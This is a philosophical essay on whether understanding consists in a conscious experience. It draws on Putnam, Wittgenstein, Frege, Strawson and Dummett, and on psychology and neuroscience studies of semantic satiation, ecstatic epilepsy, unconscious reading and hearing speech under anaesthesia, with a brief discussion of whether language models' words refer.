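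The hypnotised man may not have everything a Japanese speaker has. When a woman in Kyoto thinks that the elm by her gate is dying, she is aware of thinking about an elm. If the man has only the sounds in his head, some images and a conviction that it all makes sense, he lacks that awareness. The case then refutes the view that understanding consists of such sounds, images and convictions, but not the view that it is an awareness of what is meant. If he does have the awareness, he knows that his thought is about a dying elm, and it is hard to see why he can't say so in English when asked.

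The telepath doesn't help decide this. He knows Japanese, so he would understand the sentences he overheard and might well assume the man did too. An audience in Tokyo could make the same mistake about a soprano who learned a Japanese song by ear.

Putnam answers that when we stop our own stream of thought, we catch only words, images, sensations and feelings, never a concept as well. If he is right, the hypnotised man's inner experience lacks nothing that ours has. Defenders of conscious understanding say that they do find something more, so a story that assumes otherwise can't persuade them. But they have to explain why this awareness isn't just another item that someone could have and misapply, as Wittgenstein's man applies the drawing of a cube to a prism.

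### Laughing gas and seizures

The more modest part of Putnam's story, in which someone feels he understands but understands little or nothing, seems to happen in real life. The American psychologist and philosopher William James inhaled nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and wrote down his revelations on the spot. His notes, as reprinted in the Atlantic Monthly, include "What's mistake but a kind of take?" and a cry that something escapes, followed by the question of what escapes. He described the emotion as the strongest he had ever had. Mind Hacks' *William James on laughing gas* (2006) quotes a more orderly sentence, in which James claims that there are "no differences but differences of degree" between degrees of difference and no difference.

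James's insight was sometimes about something specific. According to The Paris Review, the gas convinced him that Hegel's philosophy was true, although in 1880 he had called it "fundamentally rotten and charlatanish". But in the account he published in 1882, he admitted that a sober reader would take his pages for meaningless drivel.

These notes are good evidence of what James felt, since he wrote them at the time, but weaker evidence that he understood nothing. He was one man experimenting on himself, nobody questioned him while the feeling lasted, and the gas may have spoiled his writing more than his thinking. He may have grasped something he couldn't write down, but nothing in the notes supports this, and he was no better able to explain it afterwards.

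Doctors have recorded similar feelings in a rare form of epilepsy. In the first seconds of an "ecstatic" seizure, while still conscious, the patient feels bliss and often extraordinary clarity. *Ecstatic Epileptic Seizures* (Gschwind and Picard, 2016) collects 52 cases from the medical literature. One man of 39 described something like a continuous series of profound "aha!" moments, with a certainty that rational doubt couldn't weaken. The closest real counterpart to Putnam's hypnotised man is a patient of 30 who saw a wise woman, who revealed the patient's ultimate mission in life. The details seemed extremely important, but the patient couldn't make them out. She admitted reducing her medication to have more seizures.

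Most of the 52 descriptions mention joy or well-being, and only a handful mention knowledge or understanding. But in later interviews at hospitals in Geneva and Marseille, Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei (2021, *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences*) identified about 20 cases, and all of these patients reported mental clarity. Picard (2023) concludes in *Ecstatic or Mystical Experience through Epilepsy* that a feeling of certainty comes first and the bliss follows from it. The earlier reports may have missed the clarity because nobody asked about it, but detailed questions can also suggest answers. Gschwind and Picard note that patients struggle to find words for these states, and that their reports depend a good deal on their vocabulary and ability to introspect. Their table lists what the patients felt and where the seizures seemed to start, but not what the patients could explain or do as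 a result.

Doctors have also produced the state with an electric current. One woman in Marseille had electrodes in her brain because surgeons were considering an operation. Doctors could repeatedly bring on the start of her ecstatic seizures by stimulating the upper front part of her insula, a region folded deep inside the brain, for three seconds. Stimulating other places didn't have this effect. By 2023, Picard knew of at least six such patients, three of them in published reports, and of one who had never had an ecstatic seizure before. But in many other patients, stimulating the same region had no such effect. A congress abstract in *ePoster* (2026) adds three patients without ecstatic epilepsy. One felt at one with the whole universe and the others described happiness or serenity, so these cases are evidence about bliss and unity more than insight.

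To explain the clarity, Picard and colleagues hypothesize that the front of the insula compares what the brain predicts with the signals that actually arrive, especially from the body, and registers surprise when the two don't match. If a seizure or electrical stimulation stops it from doing this, nothing seems surprising, and patients feel that they understand everything. This is still a conjecture, and the researchers can't yet say why stimulation affects only some patients. If it is right, people can feel that they understand because they fail to notice that anything is wrong.

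None of these patients experienced a stream of particular meanings that seemed to them just like a fluent speaker's, so their cases don't settle whether the hypnotised man is missing something. But the cases do make it hard to argue that a strong conviction of understanding is itself understanding.

### A machine that only talks about apples

If a feeling isn't enough for understanding, we can ask whether good conversation is. In the same chapter, Putnam considers Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Putnam asks whether a similar test could show that the machine refers to things. Suppose a machine passes, chatting about apples as well as anyone, but has no eyes, ears or hands and can only produce sentences in response to sentences.

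Putnam thinks that the machine doesn't refer to apples. People's talk of apples is linked to the world through perception and action. Someone who sees an apple may say "There's an apple", and someone who says "I'm going to buy some apples" may then go to the shop. The machine has neither link and couldn't recognise an apple. Two such machines could go on talking to each other even if everything else in the world disappeared. The people who built the machine had seen apples, but Putnam considers this connection too weak, because the machine would talk in the same way if there were no longer any apples.

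Putnam's other work provides an objection. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the two apart. This is a form of externalism, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes as the view that what words are about depends on things outside the speaker's mind. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) uses externalism against the argument that a language model's words can't refer because the model takes in only strings of symbols. If Putnam's "elm" could refer to elms through other speakers, a model's "apple" might refer to apples in the same way.

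The paper doesn't claim to prove that the words refer, and it treats whether the model itself refers to anything as a separate question. The word "apples" on a shop sign refers to apples even though the sign itself doesn't. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that for Putnam, belonging to a linguistic community requires certain intentions, such as intending to refer to the same kind of stuff as other speakers. Whether language models can have such intentions is controversial.

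Unlike the machine, Putnam also knew that an elm was a tree, could point to trees, and could have taken a leaf to a botanist. The machine has to rely on other speakers for every word. Even if its word "apple" refers to apples, this wouldn't show that it understands the word well, since Putnam referred to elms while only partly understanding "elm".

Putnam thinks neither an inner feeling nor conversation alone is enough for understanding. He would ask how the words of both the hypnotised man and the machine are connected to trees or apples. His conclusion about the machine applies only to systems that do nothing but exchange sentences, whereas many current language models also take in images and operate tools.

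## The word repeated until it seems meaningless

Putnam's hypnotised man feels that he understands words he can't use. Many people can produce something like the reverse by repeating a familiar word, such as "house", for half a minute, until it turns into an odd noise. The psychologist Edward Titchener, whom Tian and Huber (2010) quote in *Testing an associative account of semantic satiation*, wrote that the speaker ends up "puzzled and a morsel frightened". William James noticed the same thing with print, and in a passage that Goldstein quotes in *What does 'Experiencing Meaning' Mean?*, he says that a word we look at for long enough stares back from the paper "like a glass eye".

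If understanding a word were an experience that accompanies it, people who repeated "house" until it seemed meaningless would stop understanding it. So it matters whether they lose the ability to use the word or only the experience.

### What repetition takes away

Psychologists call the loss of meaning semantic satiation. They call the feeling that something familiar is strange *jamais vu*, French for "never seen". In *The the the the induction of jamais vu in the laboratory*, Moulin, Bell and colleagues (2020) produced this feeling by having 94 psychology students copy out each of 12 words repeatedly for up to two minutes. They asked the students to stop if a word began to feel peculiar, and to say why.

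About 70 per cent of participants stopped copying at least once because the word felt peculiar, on average after 34 copies and a little over a minute. In 43 per cent of these cases they ticked "I knew it was spelt right, but it seemed wrong". One participant wrote that the words came to look like a string of letters. In a second experiment, 120 people copied only the word "the", up to 60 times, and 55 per cent stopped because it felt peculiar.

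The instructions had warned everyone that this might happen, so some people may have reported it because they expected it. But expectation alone doesn't easily explain why the feeling was less frequent with rare words such as "usury" and "ague" than with more common ones such as "door" and "lobby".

These people still knew something about the words, since they could say the spelling was right. According to The Conversation's *Jamais vu*, one of the researchers had a similar experience while driving on a motorway. The pedals and steering wheel suddenly felt so unfamiliar that he pulled over until the feeling passed, though he could still drive well enough to reach the hard shoulder.

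Moulin and colleagues didn't test whether the students could still use the words, but other psychologists have. Smith (1984), in *Semantic satiation affects category membership decision time but not lexical priming*, had 32 people say the name of a category, such as "fruit", either 3 or 30 times. They then saw another word and decided as fast as they could whether it belonged to the category. After 30 repetitions, they took roughly 70 milliseconds longer than after 3 to accept a word that belonged, but made no more mistakes. They were no slower to reject words that didn't belong, so tiredness alone doesn't explain the delay.

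Balota and Black (1997), in *Semantic satiation in healthy young and older adults*, had people say a word aloud 2, 12 or 22 times, then judge whether it was related to another word. Young adults normally recognise a closely related pair, such as "royalty" and "queen", faster than they reject an unrelated one. This advantage shrank from 174 milliseconds after 2 repetitions to 113 after 22. Their accuracy on the related pairs didn't fall. In adults of about 70 the advantage didn't shrink, so either older people retain a word's meaning better or this method fails to detect the effect in them.

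Tian and Huber tried to find out what repetition weakens. In their experiments, people saw a category name for a second and then had to match another word to it. By the eighth to tenth showing of the same name, they were 11 to 30 milliseconds slower than with names they had seen only once, and 94 to 97 per cent of their answers were right. They didn't become slower than in the comparison trials when a new word stood for the same category each time ("pear", then "plum"), or when they only had to match a repeated word to itself. Tian and Huber take this to mean that repetition temporarily weakens the link between a word and its meaning but leaves both intact.

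Some sources describe a larger effect. *Revealing the mechanisms of semantic satiation with deep learning models* reports that repetition also makes people misclassify words more often. According to *Effects of emotion words activation and satiation on facial expression perception*, the N400, an electrical brain response, normally differs between related and unrelated words, but this difference shrinks after 30 repetitions. So repetition does more than produce a strange feeling, though people in these experiments still knew what the repeated word meant and were only slightly worse at using it for a short time.

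None of the people in these studies were both asked how a repeated word felt and required to use it. Moulin and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether Balota and Black's volunteers, who had to use the words, felt anything unusual. Someone who thinks understanding is an experience could say that the word "fruit" felt meaningful again as soon as there was a question to answer. To test this, an experimenter could ask people to rate how empty the word feels as they answer.

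A woman who has just repeated "house" forty times still seems to know what it means. If someone shouted that her house was on fire, she would run. But she has lost an experience of meaning, which is what it is like to hear or say a word as having a particular meaning.

The experience can also be missing from the start. Wittgenstein imagines agreeing with a friend on a code in which "tower" means bank. When Wittgenstein tells him to go to the tower, the friend understands and goes to the bank, although the word still feels wrong to him in this use.

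### James's feeling of "if"

A word like "house" may call up a picture, so it is easy to believe that the word brings an experience with it. "If" and "but" don't call up pictures, yet in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) James held that they have feelings of their own, just as blue and cold do. He thought we are conscious of the relations between things as well as of the things themselves.

In the *Brown Book*, notes he dictated in 1934 and 1935, Wittgenstein accepts part of this. People often make a gathering gesture with "and" and a dismissive one with "not", and they feel their hands move. But he doubts that the feeling comes every time, and asks whether the two "and"s in "Give me an apple and a pear, and leave the room" feel the same.

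He then imagines a language in which "but" means what "not" means in English. We would discover this by looking at how its speakers use "but", not at their sensations. He expects that their "but" would feel to them roughly as "not" feels to English speakers because, on his account, the feelings come from the use. A child first learns to refuse things with "not", and the dismissive feeling develops from that use.

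In the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who says that "if" and "but" feel the same to him. We might find him odd, but if he used both words as everyone else does, we would think he understood them. It also isn't clear that there is only one feeling of "if". Wittgenstein suggests saying the word in many different sentences, sometimes stressing it and sometimes stressing the word next to it.

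Wittgenstein concludes that a word's meaning is not an experience people have when they hear or say it, and that the sense of a sentence "is not a complex of such experiences". He goes further and says that even if someone had a capacity only when, and only for as long as, he had a certain feeling, the feeling would not be the capacity. This case is like Putnam's mathematician with the blue flash, except that the feeling lasts as long as the understanding does.

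The German logician Gottlob Frege had separated sense from experience half a century earlier, in his 1892 essay *On Sense and Reference*. He used "idea" for the images and feelings that a word calls up in a particular person. A painter, a horseman and a zoologist will probably connect different ideas with "Bucephalus", the name of Alexander the Great's horse. All three can still grasp the same sense, even though no one can have another person's ideas.

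Suppose the painter says that Bucephalus was black and the zoologist says he wasn't. If the sense of the sentence were an idea, each would be talking about something in his own mind, and they wouldn't be contradicting each other. So the sense must be something they can share. Goldstein quotes Frege's remark that ideas are often "saturated with feeling", and his list of things that aren't part of the thought a sentence expresses, such as the sentence's mood and fragrance.

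Frege also discussed "but", which he held expresses the same thought as "and" and merely hints at a contrast. "She was poor but honest" is true exactly when "She was poor and honest" is true. If James is right that the two words feel different, then words can differ in feeling without changing the thought a sentence expresses. There is still something to understand about "but". If a man remarked that it was raining but wet outside, we could tell that he hadn't mastered the word without asking how it felt to him.

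### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words but differ in sense, because one can be true while the other is false. If the sense of a sentence were just a collection of the experiences that go with its words, the two sentences would have the same sense.

The meaning of a sentence depends on how speakers of the language use word order and endings, and the order of the experiences that go with the words doesn't settle it. The experience of "dog" comes first in "The dog bit the man", and the experience of "man" comes first in "The man bit the dog". But "The man was bitten by the dog" also begins with the man, and it means the same as "The dog bit the man". In Latin, *canis hominem momordit* and *hominem canis momordit* both mean that the dog bit the man, because the word endings show who did what. A person who has mastered these uses of order and endings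 can tell who was bitten.

A better reply, which some philosophers defend today, is that we have an experience of the whole sentence beyond our experiences of its words. "The man bit the dog" does strike most people differently from "The dog bit the man". Part of the difference is surprise, and part may be a mental picture of a man with his teeth in a dog. Defenders of this view would say that if we take away the surprise and the picture, an awareness of what the sentence means remains.

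That may be true, but it doesn't follow that the awareness is the sense. A woman might say that the two sentences feel exactly alike to her, yet always pick the right photograph when she hears one of them. A man might hear "The dog bit the man", have the experience that other people have with "The man bit the dog", and still go to bandage the man. If we would say that both understand, then the experience isn't what makes a sentence mean one thing rather than the other.

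A defender may object that these two people are impossible, because nobody could have that awareness and get the sentence wrong. He would then have to explain how he knows which awareness a person has. If he can tell only by seeing whom they bandage, he is sorting the experiences by what people can do. He could still be right that nobody understands a sentence without some such awareness, since the woman and the man both have some.

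Wittgenstein imagines saying "a b c d" while having the experience that would normally come only to someone who had for years used "a" for "the", "b" for "weather" and so on. He asks whether the letters now mean that the weather is fine. It is hard to see how they could, since nobody could learn anything about the weather from them, and he himself couldn't use "b" to ask about tomorrow's weather. He also asks what would show that he had had that experience, and there doesn't seem to be a good answer.

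Wittgenstein tries to say "Mr. Scot is not a Scot" while meaning the first "Scot" as the nationality and the second as the name. He blinks with the effort and feels the sentence lose its meaning. His listener notices nothing and still learns that Mr. Scot isn't Scottish.

### Meaning-blindness

Goldstein reports that in lectures of 1946 and 1947, Wittgenstein used the term "meaning-blind" for hypothetical people who use words correctly but never experience them as meaning one thing or another. He compared them to the "aspect-blind," who can't see an ambiguous drawing change. Most people who look at his duck-rabbit picture see a duck and then suddenly see a rabbit. An aspect-blind person might work out that the drawing could represent either, but would never see it change from one to the other.

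A meaning-blind man would know that "till" can be a verb, as in tilling a field, or mean "until", and he could use it both ways in sentences. But if someone asked him to say "till" by itself and mean it as a verb, he wouldn't know what to do. He also wouldn't notice a word seeming to lose its meaning when he repeated it, because he wouldn't have experienced that meaning in the first place. Nearly 30 per cent of the students who copied out words never reported that one felt peculiar, but this doesn't make them meaning-blind, because the words may have kept their meaning for them.

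Would the meaning-blind man lack anything important? If a court needed to know how he meant the word "bank" in a contract, he could tell it. Wittgenstein points out that no court would need to know how he experienced the word. Most people also have few such experiences in ordinary conversation, where they say hundreds of sentences and mean them all. Wittgenstein compares a meaning coming into the mind to a dream. Most of our talk is dreamless in this sense, and all of the meaning-blind man's talk would be.

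The meaning-blind man would miss some jokes. Goldstein's example comes from the television comedy *Cheers*, in which the staff of a bar begin to suspect that Woody, their dim-witted barman, is a spy. One of them asks whether he is a plant, and another answers, "Only from the neck up." The meaning-blind man knows both senses of "plant" and could explain why other people laugh. But he wouldn't feel the jolt as one sense replaced the other, so he wouldn't find it funny.

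He might also be worse at choosing words. Wittgenstein says that people's attachment to words shows in how they choose and value them. Someone writing a letter of condolence rejects several phrases, often without being able to say what is wrong with them, before finding one that seems right. If a feeling guides this search, a man without the feeling might write worse letters. If his letters were equally good, it is harder to say what he would miss because of his blindness, apart from the pleasure of finding the phrase.

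Wittgenstein wasn't consistent about how much a meaning-blind person would lack. In some notes he imagined the meaning-blind as rather like automata, and less lively than other people. By 1949 he had dropped the term "meaning-blind", though in the published *Investigations* he still asks what someone would miss if they never experienced the meaning of a word. Goldstein thinks he dropped the term because he had invented the condition. All anyone knew about meaning-blind people was that they lacked something the rest of us have, so nobody could examine them to learn what it was.

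### Understanding a poem

Wittgenstein himself provides some of the best evidence that the experience of meaning is part of understanding, not the extra it has seemed so far. He writes that understanding a sentence is much more like understanding a theme in music than people think.

A pianist who understands a theme knows why it should slow down in one place and grow louder in another. If someone asks him what the theme is about, he may have no answer. He may compare one bar to someone drawing a conclusion, or the next to a remark in brackets, or he may play it again with a gesture. He can't express the same thing in other notes.

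Wittgenstein thinks sentences are sometimes like this. He distinguishes two senses in which people speak of understanding a sentence. In the first, another sentence that says the same thing could replace it, as "The man was bitten by the dog" could replace "The dog bit the man". In the second, no other sentence would do, and his example is understanding a poem. Tennyson's *Tithonus* begins "The woods decay, the woods decay and fall". "The forests rot, and then the trees come down" gives much the same information, but a reader who thought it would do just as well wouldn't have understood the line. Repeating "house" made the word seem empty, but in Tennyson's line the second "decay" sounds heavier than the first.

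If the exact words of a language never mattered, its speakers wouldn't mind replacing a word with a newly invented one. Goldstein borrows an extreme example of such a language from the philosopher Peter Hacker, in which each letter of every word moves forward one place in the alphabet every day, so that today's "dog" would be tomorrow's "eph". Speakers would need to know the date to choose their words, but they would know what their sentences meant. They could still report a dog bite, though it is hard to imagine them writing poetry.

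Wittgenstein says he would rather count both uses of "understand" as part of one concept than say the word has two meanings. This is a problem for the view that understanding is only a capacity, because with a poem it seems to matter how the words strike the reader. Suppose a student had memorised everything the critics say about *Tithonus* and could apply it to new poems, but no line of verse had ever struck him in any way. Many people would say that he knew a great deal about poetry but didn't understand it.

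Someone who holds that understanding is a capacity has a partial answer. Wittgenstein asks how we lead another person to understand a poem. We do it by reading it aloud with the right stress, trying a different word to show what goes wrong, or comparing the line with another. We judge whether the person has understood it in similar ways. A reader who said the line moved him deeply, but read it aloud without expression and saw no loss in "the forests rot", wouldn't persuade anyone that he understood it. So even here a feeling isn't enough. It may still be necessary, as the example of the student who had memorised the critics suggests.

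A literary hoax shows how far the experience of meaning can mislead. *The Darkening Ecliptic* was a set of poems attributed to "Ern Malley", a nonexistent poet. The hoaxers made it lapse often into nonsense, and one of its speakers finds himself to be "a dromedary that has run short of water". According to Goldstein, readers who took the poems seriously had the experience of poetic meaning and didn't notice that much of what they read made no literal sense. Some critics have since argued that a few of the poems are good. They may be right, but to show it they have to explain what is good about those poems, and feeling that the lines are profound isn't enough.

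## Two listeners to the same French news

Someone who thinks understanding is conscious can appeal to the experience of hearing ordinary speech, as well as to the feel of single words or lines of verse. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the British philosopher Galen Strawson compares two men listening to the news in French. Jacques speaks only French and Jack speaks only English. They hear the same sounds, but their experiences surely differ. Jacques hears, say, that the railway workers have called off their strike, while Jack hears a stream of foreign speech. Putnam, who reviewed the book, disagreed with most or all of it but thought it made a genuine contribution.

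### From two listeners to an experience of understanding

The argument goes like this:

1. Jacques and Jack hear the same sounds, and their ears are equally good.
2. What it is like for Jacques to listen differs from what it is like for Jack.
3. The best explanation is that Jacques understands the sounds and Jack doesn't.
4. So there is an experience of understanding, over and above the experience of hearing.

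Philosophers call this supposed extra experience cognitive phenomenology. The phrase means what it is like to think or understand something, rather than to see, hear or picture it, or to have an emotion about it.

Jacques and Jack might differ in many other ways, so the American philosopher Charles Siewert compares experiences within one person. Most people have read a paragraph while their minds wandered, then gone back and read it properly. The print looked the same both times, but the experience was different. Similarly, the ambiguous sentence "They met at the bank" sounds the same and has the same grammar whether we think of a river or of money, yet people can notice themselves switching between the two meanings.

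David Pitt argued in 2004 that people can tell at once what they are thinking only because each thought has its own distinctive feel, much as they tell a toothache from an itch. Jacques, for example, can tell that he is thinking that the strike is over, and not that the trains are late. He can also tell that he is thinking it and not merely hearing the words. But the landowner in Wright's example knows that he intends to prosecute trespassers, and it isn't obvious that he recognises the intention by how it feels. Perhaps Jacques knows his thoughts in the same way.

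### Parsing, pictures and emotion

Opponents usually accept that the two men have different experiences but explain the difference without appealing to an experience of understanding. Jesse Prinz, who holds that all consciousness is perceptual, can point out that Jacques hears separate words where Jack hears a continuous babble. Jacques may also picture a crowded platform, repeat a phrase in his head or feel relieved. Michael Tye and Briggs Wright give a similar list. They add that a thought doesn't unfold over time as a sound does, so it can't be part of a stream of experience.

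Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet say that understanding may cause a difference in experience without being part of the experience. Similarly, people who know that a wine is expensive may enjoy its taste more, even though the price isn't part of the taste.

Parsing can't be the whole difference. After the poet John Milton went blind, he had his daughters read to him in languages they could pronounce but didn't understand. After enough practice they could probably hear where one Latin word ended and the next began, but listening to Latin must still have been different for them than for their father.

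Pictures and emotions are harder to exclude. A dull sentence such as "The committee will publish revised guidance in due course" gives most people nothing to picture or feel, yet hearing it still seems different from hearing the same announcement in Finnish. Prinz could answer that even here the listener has a faint sense of ease, or that the Finnish sentence comes with a sense of being lost. It is hard to remove every accompanying image and feeling to see whether anything remains.

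Even if something does remain, and Strawson is right that there is an experience of understanding, it doesn't follow that this experience is the understanding. Jacques might mishear one word and think the strike begins tomorrow. The broadcast would seem just as meaningful to him, but he would have misunderstood it. If Jack had Jacques's experience but couldn't tell anyone what had happened on the railways, we would have no more reason to say that he understood than to say that Putnam's hypnotised man did.

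### The colour-blind woman and the tomatoes

Bourget (2015), in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, defends something closer to the stronger claim. He starts by noting that people can believe something without grasping it. A woman who sees no colours at all may correctly believe, on good authority, that ripe tomatoes are red, but she doesn't seem to grasp what she believes.

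Bourget compares two theories of what she lacks. On the inferential theory, grasping a fact depends on the part it plays in a person's reasoning. On the phenomenal theory, which he prefers, it depends on consciousness. The tomatoes are a difficult case for the inferential theory. The woman could learn that red things aren't green, that blood is red, and that red is closer to orange than to blue. She might draw all the conclusions other people draw and still be missing something.

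McSweeney endorses these arguments in *Why Mary Left Her Room*. She thinks we grasp something when we match what we experience with what we have been thinking about. The title refers to Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

Someone who thinks understanding is a capacity can reply that grasping what red is lets people do more than draw conclusions. The colour-blind woman can't pick the ripe tomatoes out of a crate or notice that one is starting to turn. She could do both with an earpiece that named the colour of whatever she pointed at, but she still couldn't imagine red or remember what it looked like. David Lewis similarly argued that when Mary leaves the room, she gains abilities rather than learning a new fact.

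Imagining red is an experience, so with this reply the capacity theorist has to concede that fully understanding some words requires being *able* to have certain experiences. It doesn't require having one at the time. A greengrocer who is asleep still understands that tomatoes are red. Bourget could say that the greengrocer isn't grasping it at that moment, which seems fair if "grasping" means conscious thinking. But when people ask whether someone understands a word, they usually mean something the person keeps while asleep.

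Bourget's distinction between believing and grasping applies to more than colours. A man may know for twenty years that smoking could kill him, and then one evening grasp it. Something does seem to happen in his mind, though he has learned no new fact. But if he carried on as before, with no more worry or regret and no thought of stopping, his friends would doubt that he had really grasped it.

A defender of conscious grasping might say that this is the wrong way round, and that the man changes his habits *because* he has grasped the danger. That could be true, but the conscious moment would then be a cause of his new capacities, in the way that swimming lessons cause the ability to swim without being that ability.

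### Swimming and speaking Spanish

In *What Do I Know When I Know a Language?* (1978), the British philosopher Michael Dummett used swimming to argue that speaking a language is more than a practical skill. A Spanish version appeared as *Practical knowledge and knowledge of language* (2019).

A person who can't swim may still know what swimming is. She can see who in the pool is doing it, and if she fell in she might find that she could do it herself. Dummett contrasts her with a P. G. Wodehouse character who, asked whether she speaks Spanish, says she doesn't know because she has never tried. The answer is absurd because a person who hasn't learned Spanish doesn't know what she would be trying to do. She also can't reliably tell who is speaking it, since two actors talking gibberish in a convincing accent could fool her.

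Dummett also stresses that speaking is a rational activity. Suppose a man in a Madrid restaurant says that he is allergic to nuts, because he wants to stay out of hospital. He can say the words for that purpose only if he knows what they mean. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* contrasts this sort of knowledge with riding a bicycle. Complicated equations describe how a cyclist gets round a corner, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. If speaking were like that, the man's words would come out right without his knowing what he was telling the waiter. Dummett had once treated the use of language as a "purely practical ability". Heck (2006) notes in *Reason and Language* that Dummett then criticized this idea intensely and that it doesn't appear in his later work.

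This is a good argument against treating speech as a knack. It gives less support to the view that understanding is an experience, because knowing something isn't an experience either. The man still knows what the Spanish word for "nuts" means while he is thinking about the wine.

A capacity theorist can also compare Spanish with chess, which is a better match than swimming. Someone who has never learned chess can't tell a real game from two people moving the pieces at random, and it would be just as absurd for her to say that she might be able to play but had never tried. Since playing chess is still a capacity, Dummett's contrast is between skills that people can recognise without having learned them and skills that they must partly learn before they can recognise them. Spanish, like chess, is the second kind.

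The capacity theorist still has to explain what it is to know what one is saying. The man in the restaurant differs from a tourist who reads the same sentence from a card without knowing what it says. If the waiter asks whether almonds are all right, only the first man can answer. He can also rephrase the warning, or correct himself if he has said "fish" by mistake. Dummett could object that the man doesn't find out what he meant by listening to his own answers. That is true, and the same difficulty arose with B, who knew at once that he could continue the series. Wittgenstein didn't fully explain this kind of knowledge.

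### Sentences that people never saw

If consciousness is necessary for understanding a sentence, nobody should understand one they haven't consciously seen or heard. Psychologists have tried to test this with continuous flash suppression. They show a sentence to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern of coloured squares to the other. The pattern keeps the sentence out of awareness, often for a second or more, before the person consciously sees it.

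In *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*, Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012) used this method with students in Jerusalem, who pressed a key as soon as they noticed any part of a Hebrew sentence. The students noticed nonsensical sentences such as "I ironed coffee" after 939 milliseconds on average, and sensible ones such as "I ironed clothes" after 959. In a second experiment, with sentences like "The bench ate a zebra", the gap was 49 milliseconds. No single word in these sentences is odd, so Sklar and colleagues concluded that the students had combined the meanings of the words before becoming aware of them. When other students saw the sentences without the flashing pattern, they noticed both kinds equally fast.

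In another experiment, the researchers hid a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4 for up to two seconds and then showed participants a number to read aloud. They read it slightly faster when it was the answer, but only for subtraction, not for addition, which people find easier. The researchers excluded 21 of the 42 participants because they did better than chance on a test of whether they could see the hidden sums, and four more because they said they had been aware of them.

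Sklar and colleagues themselves suggested another explanation of the results with sentences. "Window" and "got mad" rarely occur together, and this weak association might make "The window got mad at her" break through sooner. In that case the students needn't have understood the sentence.

Rabagliati and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of awareness for understanding language*, tried to replicate and extend these findings in ten studies, each designed to have a good chance of detecting a real effect. They found no evidence that people understood phrases, or even single words, without awareness. Sentence length and the familiarity of the alphabet made a difference, so the method can detect some unconscious processing. When they combined their results with earlier ones in a meta-analysis, they still found no good evidence that people understand sentences unconsciously.

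Rabagliati and colleagues also offered an explanation for the earlier positive results. In experiments of this kind, most sentences break through fairly quickly, but a few take a very long time. They simulated data with this shape and found that common rules for discarding extreme values produced too many false positives.

The exclusions in the arithmetic experiments raise a different problem, which David Shanks discusses in *Regressive research*. A short test of what people can see is imprecise, so some participants who saw a little will score no better than chance through bad luck. If researchers keep everyone with a low score, they include these people, and the group may have been more aware of the sums than its scores suggest.

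Newer work hasn't restored support for the claim. In *Language Processing outside the Realm of Consciousness*, Hung (2019) reported that people responded faster to a visible word if it didn't fit the grammar of a preceding phrase that they hadn't consciously seen. This is evidence about grammar, not meaning. In *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues (2025) examined grammar experiments that used a different method, in which a word appears very briefly with a mask before or after it. They found that participants were aware of the supposedly invisible words more often than expected by chance. The original tests of awareness had usually been too small to detect this.

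These experiments make it plausible that people have to be aware of a sentence's words to understand it. But we don't conclude that catching a ball is an experience just because nobody can catch one without perceiving it. The participants who failed to understand the hidden sentences hadn't seen any words, so their failure doesn't show whether people who do see the words also need a special experience of their meaning.

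### A podcast under anaesthesia

Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, studied patients who were unconscious during brain surgery for epilepsy. They recorded single cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, while playing tones to some patients and podcasts to two others. A computer program used the cells' activity to classify words by category of meaning and was right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The cells tended to respond similarly to words with similar meanings. Their activity also carried some information about words that the speaker hadn't yet said.

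*Nature* published a revised version in 2026. According to Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia*, it covers seven patients, anaesthetised mainly with propofol, who remembered none of the sounds afterwards. Janna Helfrich, an anaesthesiologist who wasn't involved in the study, told the magazine that some patients in other studies did better than chance at recognising words played to them under anaesthesia.

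The journal also published its referees' comments, under the title *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*. One referee of the first version objected that the podcast results depended on two people, and that there were no recordings of the same patients awake. The program might have been detecting a feature of speech other than its meaning. If speakers paused longer after nouns than after verbs, for example, the cells could have been responding to the pauses.

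We also can't be sure that the patients had no experiences. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* points out that a patient who doesn't respond and later remembers nothing may still have experienced something.

If the patients experienced nothing and the cells really did distinguish words by meaning, it would still be odd to say that the patients followed the podcast, because they couldn't answer a question about it then or retell it later. They still knew English during the operation, just as Ryle's sleeping man still knows French, but they had known it before the podcast began. So the study shows that some processing of meaning may happen without consciousness, but on the capacity view this processing wasn't yet understanding of what the speaker said.

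### Difficult aphorisms in Würzburg

Early in the twentieth century, psychologists in Germany and America tried to find out what understanding feels like, and they came to opposite conclusions. If understanding were an experience, we would expect people who carefully observed their own minds to agree about it.

At the University of Würzburg in 1907, Karl Bühler read aphorisms and hard questions aloud to a few experienced observers, mostly fellow academics. One aphorism was that those who lack virtues paint them in the most glowing colours. Bühler asked whether the observer understood, and timed him with a stopwatch until he answered yes or no. The observer then described everything he had experienced before answering. Observers mentioned scraps of words and images, but often said that these weren't what mattered and that they had been aware of a thought, such as how the aphorism related to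 something they already knew, without picturing it or putting it into words. Bühler concluded that thoughts are conscious elements in their own right.

Wilhelm Wundt, who had founded the first laboratory of experimental psychology, immediately attacked the method. He thought an observer in a proper experiment should know when the event will begin, attend closely to it, and be able to repeat it and vary the conditions. Bühler's observers didn't know what was coming. They couldn't work out a hard aphorism and watch themselves doing so at the same time, so they had to describe it from memory. They also couldn't repeat the experience, because an aphorism is puzzling only the first time. Bühler published a reply in 1908, but it is hard to see how he could have met the last objection, since anyone who studies the moment of understanding has to use something the person hasn't yet understood.

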